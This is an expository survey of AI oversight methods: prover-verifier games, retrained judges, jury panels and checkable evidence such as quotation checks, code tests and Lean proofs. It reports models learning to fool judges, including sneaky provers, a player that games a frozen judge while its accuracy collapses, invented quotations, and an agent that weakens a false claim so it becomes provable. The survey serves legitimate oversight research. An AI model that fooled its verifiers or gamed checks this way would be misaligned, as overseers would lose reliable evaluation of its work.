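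These attackers also needed more steps against verifiers from later rounds. After the initial round, no attacker beat the verifier within 8,000 steps when it had a hundredth of the prover's computing power. When it had a thousandth, two of the three kinds of attacker kept finding exploits until round 4. The researchers acknowledge that their attacks were far from complete and that there is no simple way to test a verifier against every possible sneaky prover.

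When the verifier had only a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power, training became unstable and the prover wrote repetitive nonsense. When the verifier was as large as the prover, it did not become more robust, and the solutions were hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a prover can predict the mistakes of a verifier much like itself, but they can't rule out poor training settings as the cause.

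### What people could check

In the main human test, Kirchner and colleagues had 75 people judge solutions in 45 seconds each, without a calculator or scratch paper, and collected almost 16,000 judgements. People judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and more quickly in later rounds. By the end, its solutions were about as easy to check as the original model's, and many more of them were right.

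This is evidence that solutions written for a small model to check can also be easier for people to check. But the mathematics was simple and the time limit strict, so it is unclear whether the result would hold for an expert who spends a day on a difficult proof.

The evidence on sneaky solutions is weaker because it comes only from an earlier pilot, in which ten people had a minute to judge each solution. Their accuracy fell from round to round. They judged the rounds in order over about a month, so the researchers warn that practice or tiredness may have affected the results. Practice should have made people better at spotting errors and so hidden part of the decline. Tiredness could have caused the decline even if the solutions had not become harder to judge.

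OpenAI reports that the method improved accuracy half as much as training only for correct answers. The researchers call the accuracy lost to legibility a *legibility tax*. They suggest that a model might avoid it by solving the problem first and then writing a separate explanation.

### Separating the solver from the explainer

In February 2026, *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee) developed this suggestion. Kim and Lee first train a *solver* only to get the right answers, then freeze it. A *faithful translator* rewrites the solver's solution so that the verifier can check it, and must keep the solver's answer. A *sneaky translator* writes a convincing argument for a wrong answer. Kim and Lee give it the right answer so that it knows which answer to avoid without solving the problem. The verifier learns to distinguish right solutions from wrong ones.

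They prove that if the verifier leads, the equilibria are exactly the arrangements in which the faithful translator keeps the solver's answer and the verifier is complete and sound. In equilibrium, the verifier must do as well as one that makes no errors, because it could always choose that strategy. If it gave any credit to a wrong solution, the sneaky translator would submit that solution and the verifier would lose points. If the faithful translator changed the solver's answer, it could earn more by changing it back.

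The theorem therefore assumes that a perfect verifier is among the available strategies, which is very unlikely for a small model on hard problems. The theorem also doesn't require the solver to be right, so the faithful translator sometimes has to argue for a wrong answer, which the verifier must reject. In practice, Kim and Lee adjusted the reward to penalize the faithful translator for making a wrong answer look especially convincing.

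The experiment used two rounds of the game on school mathematics, with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model as solver and translator and a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model as verifier. The table shows accuracy on 1,024 new problems.

| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained only for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver with faithful translator | 56.9% |
| Prover from the ordinary game | 22.3% |

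The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8 per cent of the time, so it was bound to be about as accurate as the solver. A translator that copied the solution word for word would have been just as accurate. Kim and Lee did not test the important question, which is whether people found the translator's explanations easier to check. They did observe that the explanations became shorter and better organised, and that the sneaky translator needed more steps in the second round.

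The comparison with the ordinary game may also exaggerate the benefit. The ordinary prover had to write its proof without working through the problem first, which Kim and Lee say could have been another main cause of its low accuracy. Their result supports separating the two tasks, but does not show that legibility can be achieved without losing accuracy.

### A direct comparison

*Round-trip Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which trains models on chemistry, gives two reasons for freezing a judge. A judge that changes during training can make learning unstable, because the same answer may earn different rewards at different times. A fixed judge also makes it easier to tell what caused an improvement.

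Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Cooper*, tested both approaches on mathematics problems. Their judge, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that saw the correct answer alongside each solution, was right 89 per cent of the time on a standard test. They kept one version frozen and updated the other at every training step, using pairs of solutions to the same problem. The better solution in each pair was one that the player had written and an answer-checking program had accepted. Another model produced the worse one by rewriting the better one to end in a wrong answer.

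The table shows the players' average accuracy on five sets of problems. In the last row, the answer-checking program set the rewards by itself.

| Source of reward | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 54.9% | 38.5% |
| Frozen judge | 38.9% | 24.8% |
| Retrained judge | 58.0% | 42.7% |
| Answer-checking program | 57.5% | 42.2% |

With the frozen judge, the Qwen model's accuracy collapsed after about 120 steps while its rewards rose almost to the maximum. The model had learned to fool a judge that had access to the correct answer. With the retrained judge, rewards stayed at about half the maximum and accuracy kept improving.

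The judge remained stable during retraining. Its accuracy on the standard test stayed close to 89.7 per cent throughout, so an ordinary test would have shown little difference between the two judges. Retraining presumably changed which mistakes the judge made and whether the player could keep using them.

The retrained judge depended on the checking program for its labels, and the last row of the table shows that the program did nearly as well without any judge. The program accepted only 63 per cent of correct solutions in a preliminary test, often because it could not find the answer in an unusual layout, but 96 per cent of the solutions it accepted were correct. The retrained judge could reward some of the correct solutions that the program missed, but this added only about half a percentage point.

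### The need for true labels

Retraining requires a way to identify which of the judge's verdicts were wrong. If developers trained the judge on its own verdicts, it would learn to repeat its mistakes. Zhou's experiment, in which a single model wrote answers and judged them, shows that a changing judge is not enough without correct labels.

Even the choice of labelled examples can distort a judge. Hammond and Adam-Day ran a version of the game in which GPT-4o models argued about whether a program was correct and a smaller verifier, GPT-4o-mini, decided. Half of the programs contained a subtle bug. Over eight rounds, they retrained the models on earlier conversations. In the best versions, where the verifier could question one or two provers, it became about 11 per cent more accurate than a verifier trained alone.

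Hammond and Adam-Day at first trained the verifier only on conversations that ended in a correct verdict. In debate, and when it worked alone, the verifier already tended to reject programs, so most of its correct verdicts were rejections, and training on them strengthened this tendency. The researchers corrected this by replacing some of the verifier's verdicts with the true labels. In every version of the game, this reduced the share of programs that the verifier got wrong on all ten attempts.

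Retraining the judge requires labels, which limits its use for scalable oversight. If developers know the right answers, they can often reward the player directly for giving them. A trained judge is most useful if it learns from questions with known answers and can then evaluate answers to questions where the right answer is unknown. Kirchner and colleagues hope that training on many subjects would make this possible, but they trained on only one.

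### How long a trained judge stays useful

*On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied how well trained judges handle new questions and answers from new models. The researchers divided nine language models into an older, weaker group, which solved 17 to 26 per cent of a set of difficult mathematics problems, and a newer, stronger group, which solved 42 to 50 per cent. The judge had to choose between a right and a wrong answer from the same model. The researchers trained each of three judge models by three methods, giving nine combinations.

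Every judge trained on the weaker models' answers did worse on the stronger models' answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. The new answers may have been unfamiliar, or the stronger models' mistakes may have been harder to find. Retraining separates these two causes because it changes the judge but not the test. Judges trained on the stronger models' answers did better on that test in all nine combinations, by 0.3 to 7.6 points, so unfamiliarity caused at least part of the drop.

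Retrained judges lost little of their ability to assess older answers. On the weaker models' answers, they scored between 3.3 points lower and 2.1 points higher than judges trained on those answers. Singh and colleagues also took judges trained on older answers and trained them further on newer ones. On the newer answers, two of the three judge models scored within a point of what they achieved by starting training again. On the older answers, all three stayed within two points of their original scores.

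In 17 of 18 comparisons, a judge did worse on questions it had not trained on than on new answers to familiar questions, by up to 10.2 points, even though the new questions came from the same collection as the old ones. This is a problem for the plan to train a judge where the answers are known and use it where they aren't, because questions that nobody can answer would probably differ much more from the training questions.

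None of these models had trained against the judges, so the drops measure ordinary change from one model to the next. A player looking for a judge's weaknesses could make the judge out of date much faster.

### Forgetting and co-adaptation

If developers retrain a judge only on the latest tricks, it may stop catching older ones, and a player can then return to them. Developers usually guard against this by keeping old examples in the training data. Kirchner and colleagues gave all previous rounds equal weight. Kim and Lee doubled the weight with each round, so after rounds 0, 1 and 2, solutions from round 2 made up 57 per cent of the mixture and those from round 0 made up 14 per cent. The judge learns about new tricks faster when recent rounds get more weight, but it sees fewer examples of old ones.

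The judge and the player may also adapt to each other without getting closer to the truth. For example, the provers in Kirchner and colleagues' alternative version have different styles, so the verifier could do well in training by recognising the helpful prover's style, and the helpful prover could do well by keeping it. A dishonest prover that copied the style would then fool the verifier. In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues warn that a player and its judge may settle on a better-hidden form of the same problem.

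A judge may have to learn from interaction. *Verify to Amplify* (2026) studies a verifier that checks each step as several weak models solve a problem together. If the verifier wrongly accepts a step, the models continue from there and may reach situations that never arise with a perfect verifier. The paper proves that training only on conversations from a perfect verifier can require many more examples. A fixed collection of good and bad arguments may likewise lack the situations that a judge's own mistakes create.

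### Errors that no sneaky prover finds

Retraining repairs only the errors that appear in the training data. Suppose a prover writes 100,000 solutions in a round, and one solution in a million contains a certain kind of mistake that the verifier would accept. There is a 90 per cent chance that the mistake never appears in that round, in which case the verifier won't learn to reject it and the sneaky prover will seem unable to fool the verifier. A more capable prover, or one that trains for longer, may still find the mistake later.

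Repeated rounds of retraining do make the verifier more robust. Kirchner and colleagues also trained provers that had no assigned role and were rewarded only for a high verifier score. In each round, they let the prover train until its accuracy fell below 20 per cent, then retrained the verifier on the prover's labelled solutions. In later rounds, the prover generally trained for longer before its accuracy collapsed. In the pilot study, however, people became no better at judging the solutions, so a more robust verifier did not clearly make the prover more legible.

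*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found a similar pattern in simulations that used a stronger model as the ground truth. Exploitation of the reward model shrank with each round of retraining, but the gains levelled off after about three rounds and exploitation never disappeared. The safest method was to restart the player from its original state each round, as Kirchner and colleagues did, but this limited how much the player could improve.

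### Why people cannot be the verifier

Developers can't retrain a person in the same way. If Kirchner and colleagues had asked someone to study one solution to each of the verifier's roughly 50,000 problems, at 45 seconds each, a single round would have taken more than 600 hours. They also reset the verifier after every round, which isn't possible with a person, who gets tired and remembers earlier rounds.

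People can learn from feedback, but whoever gives it has to know the right answers. The detective-story debates suggested that knowing about a weakness may not be enough to overcome it either.

Kirchner and colleagues therefore use a small model as a stand-in for people and hope that solutions it can check will also be clear to people. They also suggest using the sneaky prover's subtle mistakes to train models to write critiques that could help people find errors. But the sneaky prover is a model trained to mislead, and in the pilot study its mistakes became harder for people to spot as training went on. Hammond and Adam-Day warn that training powerful systems to persuade a weaker verifier, even another AI model, could also lead to people being manipulated.

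## Panels of judges and errors they share

Developers can show each argument to several judges, instead of retraining one, and reward the player according to the majority verdict. This doesn't require knowing the correct answers, and the judges can be people or models. Voudouris, Witte and Akata see juries as a partial remedy for judges' blind spots.

### The arithmetic of juries

Suppose three judges are each right 70 per cent of the time and err independently. All three are right in 34.3 per cent of cases (0.7³) and exactly two in 44.1 per cent (3 × 0.7² × 0.3), so the majority is right 78.4 per cent of the time. The Marquis de Condorcet gave the general result, now called the *jury theorem*, in 1785. If judges err independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the probability that the majority is right rises towards certainty as the panel grows.

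If the three judges always make the same mistakes, the panel is right 70 per cent of the time, the same as a single judge. On questions where each judge is right only 40 per cent of the time, the majority of three independent judges is right 35.2 per cent of the time, which is worse than one judge. *Who Reviews The Reviewers?* (2022) describes the theorem as resting "on a knife's edge", because a panel's accuracy falls toward zero as judges are added if each is even slightly more likely to be wrong than right.

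Judges who never speak to each other can still make the same errors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that shared evidence, concepts and methods influence all their votes. Judges may be independent within each kind of question, but then some kinds will mislead most of them.

Suppose 60 per cent of questions are ordinary and 40 per cent are misleading, and each judge is right 90 per cent of the time on ordinary questions and 40 per cent of the time on misleading ones. Each judge is again right 70 per cent of the time overall. A panel of three is right 72.4 per cent of the time and a panel of nine 70.6 per cent. A very large panel gets every ordinary question right and every misleading one wrong, so it is right 60 per cent of the time.

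The judges of a debate also share its transcript. In *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, Dietrich and List argue that jurors' votes usually depend on a common body of evidence, and that Condorcet's model leaves this out. In a debate, the players write that evidence, so if neither mentions the decisive fact, extra judges cannot find it in the transcript.

### What a panel rewards

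These averages assume that debaters cannot steer debates toward the misleading questions, where a panel of three does worse than a single judge.

Players can also look for tricks that work on several judges. Suppose each judge independently accepts a plainly argued wrong answer 30 per cent of the time, but a judge fooled by a trick always accepts the wrong answer. The table shows how often the majority accepts it.

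| Panel size | No trick | Trick that fools one judge | Trick that fools every judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 22% | 51% | 100% |
| 9 | 10% | 19% | 100% |

A larger panel makes a trick that fools only one judge much less valuable, but it doesn't reduce the value of a trick that fools them all. Training against a panel therefore pushes players toward the errors its members share. Even when the members' errors are nearly independent on ordinary questions, players can exploit a single shared weakness if they can reach it regularly, so the panel gives less protection than its average independence suggests.

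There is evidence that players find shared errors even when they train against only one judge. Wang reports that the errors players learned against one frozen judge also got past judges from other model families, as Zhou had found earlier. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* reports that a doubt the judges shared led the trained model to refuse, and that using a jury did not prevent this. It also notes that combining several reward models reduces reward hacking but does not eliminate it, partly because the models share errors. A panel would probably help more against tricks that work mainly on a player's own judge, like those of Arnesen and colleagues' consultant.

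### How much AI judges' errors overlap

Two judges' errors have a correlation of 1 if they are wrong on exactly the same questions and 0 if their errors are unrelated. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, uses the average correlation between pairs, ρ, to convert a panel of *n* judges into an equivalent number of independent ones:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ).

Kohli tested a panel of nine models from seven families and found a correlation (ρ) of 0.39, which makes the panel worth about 2.2 independent judges. At that correlation, no panel, however large, could be worth more than 1/0.39, or about 2.6, independent judges.

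Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) made similar measurements with small open models and leading commercial ones in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*. *SynthAVE* (2026) reports similar measurements for judges of product labels in online shops.

| Source | Panel | Average correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 models | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 combinations of model and prompt | 0.36 | 2.6 |
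| Hossain and colleagues | 5 small models, each with 2 prompts | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues | GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 |

The effective number measures how much averaging reduces noise, but does not by itself predict how often the majority is right. Kohli therefore also compared verdicts directly, on the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The panel was right 72 per cent of the time, whereas independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have been right about 94 per cent of the time. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

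The correct answer in that test was the one most of 100 people had chosen, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. But ambiguity cannot fully explain why the judges share errors, because the panel was equivalent to only 2.0 independent judges on a separate test with fixed answers.

Choosing judges from different companies helps less than one might expect. The three pairs with the most similar errors in Kohli's panel all came from different companies. The GPT, Claude and Grok judges were each right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. When Hossain and colleagues combined six leading models with five weaker open ones, the effective number of independent judges doubled from 1.9 to 3.8, but the majority was right 91.5 per cent of the time, compared with 93.3 per cent for GPT, Claude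 and Grok alone. On a second set of questions, about safety, the larger panel did better, at 71 per cent compared with 68 per cent.

The average correlation between judges' votes can also fall as a panel becomes less reliable. Hossain and colleagues simulated a weakness concentrated in one group of judges and increased the share of questions it affected to 20 per cent. The correlation fell from 0.22 to 0.07, so a developer who monitored only that figure would have thought the panel was becoming more independent and improving, but only 79 per cent of its most strongly supported verdicts were still right.

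Unanimous verdicts are also less reliable than they look. In Kohli's main test they were wrong 9.1 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.02 per cent if the judges' errors had been independent. They were still much more reliable than split verdicts, which were wrong 37 per cent of the time, but nobody had trained a player to fool these judges. Dewan, in *When Consensus Acquits*, argues that if someone may have forced a court to agree, the best defence is to treat consensus as a sign of capture and refuse to convict on it. A unanimous verdict may warrant similar suspicion when the judges have heard a trained debater, although judges also agree when a question is easy.

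### Small models as a jury

*SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, June 2026) tested 16 small models, each with at most 14 billion parameters, as judges of answers to mathematics, science and general reasoning questions. The judges could see the correct answer. The best, Phi-4, was right in 89.55 per cent of almost 65,000 verdicts.

Laddha and colleagues then formed all ten possible three-judge juries from the five best models. The best jury was right 89.61 per cent of the time and the worst 88.82 per cent. The best jury beat Phi-4 alone by 0.06 percentage points, which is less than the sampling error, and took three times as many model runs. The researchers attribute the small gain to the top judges sharing most of their mistakes. When they let judges criticise each other's verdicts, every group they tried was less accurate than its best member alone.

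A panel's best member is a demanding benchmark, because developers need correct answers to identify that member. The nine judges in Kohli's main test averaged 67.5 per cent accuracy. The panel scored 4.5 points higher, which only matched the best judge. The panel in *SynthAVE* outperformed all its members. A panel can therefore protect developers from choosing a poor judge, even if it is little more accurate than a good one.

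More sophisticated ways of combining votes have not helped much. Kohli tried weighting judges by their accuracy and estimating each judge's typical mistakes, but the methods that gave stable results closed at most 11 per cent of the gap between the panel and independent judges.

### People voting after a debate

In their 2026 experiments on little-known technologies, Carro and colleagues tested panels of people and of AI models as well as single judges. Some of the 507 people began with a mistaken general belief, such as that nobody has built a reliable supersonic aircraft. Each person chose between two specific statements, for example that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or that it funded research into them and then gave up.

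People then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, or questioned a single copy acting as a consultant, and chose again. The debaters did not know what the judges believed and had not been trained against these judges or panels.

| Procedure | Right before | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy, one judge | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, one judge | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, majority of three | 43.1% | 62.5% |
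| Debate, vote of three weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| Debate, then discussion among people | 52.0% | 62.2% |
| Debate, then discussion with two AI models | 50.5% | 57.1% |

A debate led 21 per cent of single judges to correct a wrong answer and 4 per cent to abandon a right one. Consultancy raised people's average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100 without making them more accurate. But only 92 people judged the debates and 80 the consultancies. The debate judges also started with lower scores, which left them more room to improve. The difference between the final scores, 57.6 per cent for debate and 48.8 per cent for consultancy, could easily be due to chance.

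The people in the voting rows never voted together; the researchers afterwards formed 72 groups of three from people who had read the same debate. With so few groups, the weighted vote's accuracy of 65.3 per cent has a margin of error of about 11 points either way, so it does not establish that a weighted vote is better than a single judge. Weighted voting was right in 47 groups and simple majority voting in 45.

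The simple majority did about as well as the jury arithmetic predicts. About 59 per cent of the people who judged these debates were right afterwards, and a majority of three independent judges with that accuracy would be right 63 per cent of the time.

Voting helped much less when the members shared a mistake. Groups in which most members began with the correct general belief were right 83 per cent of the time after the debate. Groups in which most began with the mistaken belief were right 42 per cent of the time, up from 19 per cent before the debate but still below the 50 per cent expected from a coin toss.

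Discussion after the debate did not measurably improve accuracy. After people talked among themselves for three to ten minutes, their accuracy went from 63.0 to 62.2 per cent, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71.

### AI panels and the pull of the majority

The AI judges could already answer most of the questions, so Carro and colleagues instructed some to hold the correct general belief and others the mistaken one. Each panel had three or seven judges, and one side had a majority of one. The majority was mistaken in half of the panels, so many of the scores are close to 50 per cent.

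Uniform panels, made up of copies of Claude Sonnet 4, did not reliably become more accurate with more members. After a debate, a simple majority was right 53.8 per cent of the time with three judges and 56.3 per cent with seven, a difference that could be due to chance. With votes weighted by confidence, seven judges were right 62.1 per cent of the time after the debate, compared with 63.1 per cent before reading it.

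The researchers also had panels discuss the debate. Mixed panels drew their members from five models and gave them different demographic profiles.

| Panel | Right after the debate | Right after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| 3 copies, required to agree | 49.0% | 44.0% |
| 3 copies | 50.5% | 50.0% |
| 7 copies | 50.9% | 48.1% |
| 3 mixed judges | 59.5% | 63.1% |
| 7 mixed judges | 58.3% | 64.3% |

After the researchers corrected for the number of tests, only two results were statistically significant, the loss when copies had to agree and the gain for seven mixed judges. Panels of copies drifted toward the majority view. In panels of three copies, 25 per cent of judges in the minority changed their answer during the discussion, compared with 8 per cent of those in the majority. When the panel had to agree, the figures were 54 and 5 per cent.

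This conformity did not tend to move judges towards the right answer. Among the three copies that were free to disagree, 26 per cent of minority judges with the right answer gave it up, while 18 per cent of those with the wrong answer corrected it. That difference could be due to chance, but in mixed panels minority judges were more likely to correct a wrong answer than to give up a right one, and with seven judges the contrast between uniform and mixed panels was clear.

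Mixed panels differed from uniform ones in both their models and their demographic profiles, so the experiment cannot show which kind of diversity helped. Carro and colleagues also did not test voting in mixed panels, although voting had worked better than discussion in uniform ones. The judges' mistaken beliefs came from instructions that also told them to change their minds if the debate gave them good reason. Some changes of mind may therefore reflect how each model follows instructions rather than how it weighs an argument.

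## Tying arguments to evidence that can be checked

Opponents, retrained judges and panels all leave the verdict to someone a player might persuade. Developers can also base part of the decision on a check whose result does not depend on how well anyone argues. A program can compare a quotation with its source, run code on a chosen input, or confirm every step of a formal proof.

### What a check takes out of the game

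In the payoff model, the true side wins with probability 0.5 + a + b_T − b_F, which is 45 per cent in the earlier example with a = 0.2, b_T = 0.05 and b_F = 0.30. Suppose the false side gets its 0.30 by inventing a quotation. If a program exposes every invented quotation, the false side has to use its next best exploit. If that is a genuine but misleading quotation worth 0.15, the true side wins 60 per cent of the time. If it is a trick worth 0.28, the true side wins only 47 per cent. A check therefore raises the true side's chance of winning by the difference in value between the exploit it blocks and the best one left.

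The judge also has to act on the result. If the judge ignores the program's warning 60 per cent of the time, an invented quotation is still worth 0.18 on average. That is more than the genuine but misleading one is worth, so the false side will keep inventing quotations.

### Quotations from a hidden text

In Michael and colleagues' debates, the interface highlighted every passage that a debater copied word for word from the story. Each speech was limited to 750 characters, of which at most 250 could be quotation, so the two debaters together could reveal up to 1.8 per cent of an average story per round. The researchers chose questions that readers had marked as needing more than a sentence or two of context, because a single quotation could otherwise have settled the question. Judges in debates needed 61 per cent as much quoted text as judges in consultancies.

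Khan and colleagues used a program that labelled a quotation "verified" if it exactly matched the story and "unverified" otherwise, and they told the judge to trust only verified quotations. They also tested the effects of quotations and arguments separately, with GPT-4 Turbo as both advocate and judge. When advocates could argue but not quote, the judge became less accurate in both debate and consultancy, because advocates for the wrong answer could lie more easily. When advocates could quote but not argue, the judge was much more accurate than when they could do both. The arguments evidently helped the false side more than the true side, but the researchers kept them because they are more natural for human readers.

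A quotation can match the text exactly and still be unrepresentative. Suppose a story reads, "Mara told the guard she had burned the letter. That night she took it out of her boot." A debater who claims that the letter is gone can quote the first sentence, and the program will verify it. An opponent can reply with the second sentence, but a consultant arguing alone can leave it out. Many consultants in Khan and colleagues' experiments left out contrary evidence. When a judge asked for such evidence and got none, the judge could not easily tell whether the consultant was hiding it or there was none to find. Ruling out forgery turns the game into a disclosure game, where unraveling still depends on a sceptical judge or an informed opponent.

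Debaters can quote from more than one hidden text. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) told debaters arguing about factual claims to mark their evidence and give each source's web address. A program could confirm that a passage appears at that address, but not that the source is right.

Even the simplest of these checks could have helped in Kenton and colleagues' experiments, where the critic, Bob, made up quotations when arguing to a weakened judge. The problem and Alice's solution were both in the transcript, so a program could have searched them for each passage that Bob put in quotation marks. The researchers already reduced Bob's reward in proportion to how far he exceeded the word limit, and could have penalised false quotations in the same way. This penalty would not have stopped him from using capital letters or quibbling about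 wording.

### Running the program

A dispute about code is often easy to settle if someone names a specific input. In one example from *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, a judge without a critic worked through the three sample inputs and one trivial case, and accepted a wrong program. In the debate, the critic argued that the program failed on a star graph, a network in which one central point connects to all the others. The judge worked through the critic's reasoning, then devised a test that neither debater had run and rejected the program.

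That judge worked out the program's behaviour by reasoning. So did the gpt-oss judge that accepted a faulty program because it relied on a nonexistent special rule for the input 0. Running that program would have exposed the mistake.

However, a test covers only the inputs it includes. A program that fails on one input in 1,000 will pass 100 random tests about 90 per cent of the time. The problem is worse if the tests are fixed and a player trains against them. For example, Wen and colleagues' model learned to write programs that passed two easy tests, but it did not become much more accurate. A critic who can read the program may be able to find the input that breaks it without random testing.

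### Critics who must name a real failure

*RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a training method built around such a critic. A generator writes a text or a program, and the critic names one specific failure it expects, such as a wrong date in a biography or an input the program will mishandle. An outside validator checks only that point. The critic receives 1 if the validator confirms the failure, otherwise the generator receives 1, and the other receives 0.

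Let R(a, c) be 1 if output a meets requirement c and 0 otherwise. An output is fully correct if it meets every requirement, so that the minimum of R(a, c) over all requirements is 1. The generator therefore tries to choose an output that maximises R, while the critic looks for the requirement that minimises it. With a perfect critic, an output that passes the critic's chosen check would pass every other check too.

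Unlike Kenton and colleagues' critic, this one cannot earn more by using harsher language. It also gains nothing from inventing an error, because the validator for biographies checks whether the disputed fact appears in the text and whether it agrees with Wikipedia.

The table shows results for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model that wrote eight-sentence biographies of 50 people it had not trained on. The second row shows results for a model trained on scores from a reward model that checked nothing.

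| Source of reward | Correct facts | Wrong facts | Share correct | Checks during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 22.5 | 12.0 | 65.3% | – |
| Reward model | 23.3 | 8.9 | 72.3% | – |
| Validator checks every fact | 25.1 | 3.8 | 86.7% | 438,949 |
| Validator checks the critic's choice | 24.3 | 3.0 | 88.9% | 76,800 |

The critic reduced the resources needed for checking by a factor of 5.7. Accuracy was only slightly higher than when every fact was checked, and the biographies contained slightly fewer correct facts.

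Wu and colleagues then tested the method with parts removed, using a smaller Qwen model. When they replaced the validator's findings with random labels, the share of correct facts after training was 60.7 per cent, slightly below the 61.9 per cent before training. When they kept the validator but froze the critic, the share rose to 82.5 per cent, slightly above the 81.7 per cent they got when the critic kept training. But the model trained with the frozen critic had learned to write less. Its biographies contained 17.8 correct facts on average, down from 19.6 before training, while the full method raised the number to 21.6. The validator checks only what the text contains, so leaving facts out can raise the score here too.

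On programming problems, the full method outperformed both a reward model and training on a fixed set of tests. With one base model, its average score across several benchmarks was 53.2, compared with 49.1 for the reward model, 52.3 for the fixed tests and 50.8 before training. It ran about 192,000 tests during training, while the fixed-test method ran 7.86 million. With a second base model, it led the fixed-test method by 0.7 points.

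A frozen critic soon became less useful on these problems as well. At first, 42.3 per cent of its proposed tests exposed a real error. After three rounds, this had fallen to 33.9 per cent, because its tests had become minor variations on earlier ones and the generator had learned to avoid them. The critic that kept training stayed above 39 per cent. The generator performed only slightly better with that critic, scoring 93.3 per cent rather than 92.1 per cent on a benchmark of 164 problems, a difference of two problems.

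A reliable validator removes the critic's incentive to mislead, but the generator can still exploit any failure that the critic does not name or the validator does not recognise. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that noisy training data hurt their code validator, though the method still improved average scores.

### Proofs that nobody has to read

In a formal proof, a program checks that every step follows from the definitions and axioms. Eloquence helps neither side, so b_T and b_F are both zero. If the checker works correctly, it accepts no proof of a false statement, and a player with a proof of a true statement always wins. The value of a in the payoff model is then at its maximum of 0.5.

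Length also stops being a problem for the judge. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem filled 129 pages and took months to verify. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude wrote a complete version in the proof language Lean in 11 days. That version has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems, so a computer can check it even though it is far too long for a person to check.

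Software can be proved correct in the same way, though the guarantee depends on the statement proved. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The project, a collaboration with the company Theorem, began with *fuzz tests*, which run a program on many generated inputs to see whether any makes it fail. A fuzz test can show only that the inputs it tried were safe, while a proof can cover every input up to a set size.

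EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 entry points, the places where the tests call the libraries. They establish that the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a condition the programmer wrote into the code). They apply to inputs under 64 megabytes and to a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux.

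A library could satisfy all of this and still return wrong answers that no assertion tests for, or fail when another program calls it in a different way. A stronger guarantee requires proving more about the code. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian-language news report, Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's code for the zlib compression format follows the format's published specification.

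### A valid proof of the wrong statement

A player who cannot prove a false claim may be able to change it into one that can be proved. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026), a blog post from a software verification company, gives an example from a benchmark called FaithformBench. The researchers gave an AI system a deliberately false claim to translate into Lean: if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct value is 9 × 5 = 45). The system's translation added the condition that x is a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the translated claim could be proved.

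Tolmach and Klaus also cite a study in which 89.5 per cent of an AI agent's translations of graduate-level mathematics were valid Lean, but only 60.5 per cent were faithful to the original. They point out that an agent rewarded for completing a proof has a reason to weaken the statement. With software, a proof may also apply to an AI system's inaccurate model of a program instead of the program itself. In one benchmark, AI-written models of real systems scored close to 100 per cent for syntax but about 46 per cent for matching the actual code.

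The Anthropic project avoided some of these problems. It took the statements to be proved from existing fuzz tests, which gave the prover less room to choose easier ones. Its proofs covered compiled machine code, so they did not rely on an AI system's account of the source code.

Developers of an oversight game could similarly fix the statement before the players begin, or let an opponent challenge it. The judge would then have to decide whether a short statement captures the original question, which is much easier than reading millions of lines. But this again requires judgement, and an exploitable judge may get it wrong. In another study that Tolmach and Klaus cite, AI judges missed a quarter of the faulty specifications.

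### Whether judges use the checks

A judge may ignore a check it is given. Khan and colleagues found that AI judges sometimes believed unverified quotations despite being instructed not to trust them. Developers can avoid this by removing quotations that fail the check before the judge reads the debate, or by basing the reward directly on the check's result, as Wu and colleagues did.

People may judge better when they focus on concrete evidence. After the detective-story debates, Liu and colleagues analysed written explanations from 242 judges. The 56 who relied mainly on physical evidence were right 77 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for the other 186.

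Most of this difference came from one story, about a stolen necklace, in which heel marks were an important clue. In that story, 29 of the 34 judges who cited physical evidence were right, compared with 4 of the 16 who did not. The pattern was reversed in the easiest story, where 12 of the 19 judges who cited physical evidence were right, compared with 31 of the other 41. Only three of the 56 judges who cited physical evidence came from the other two stories.

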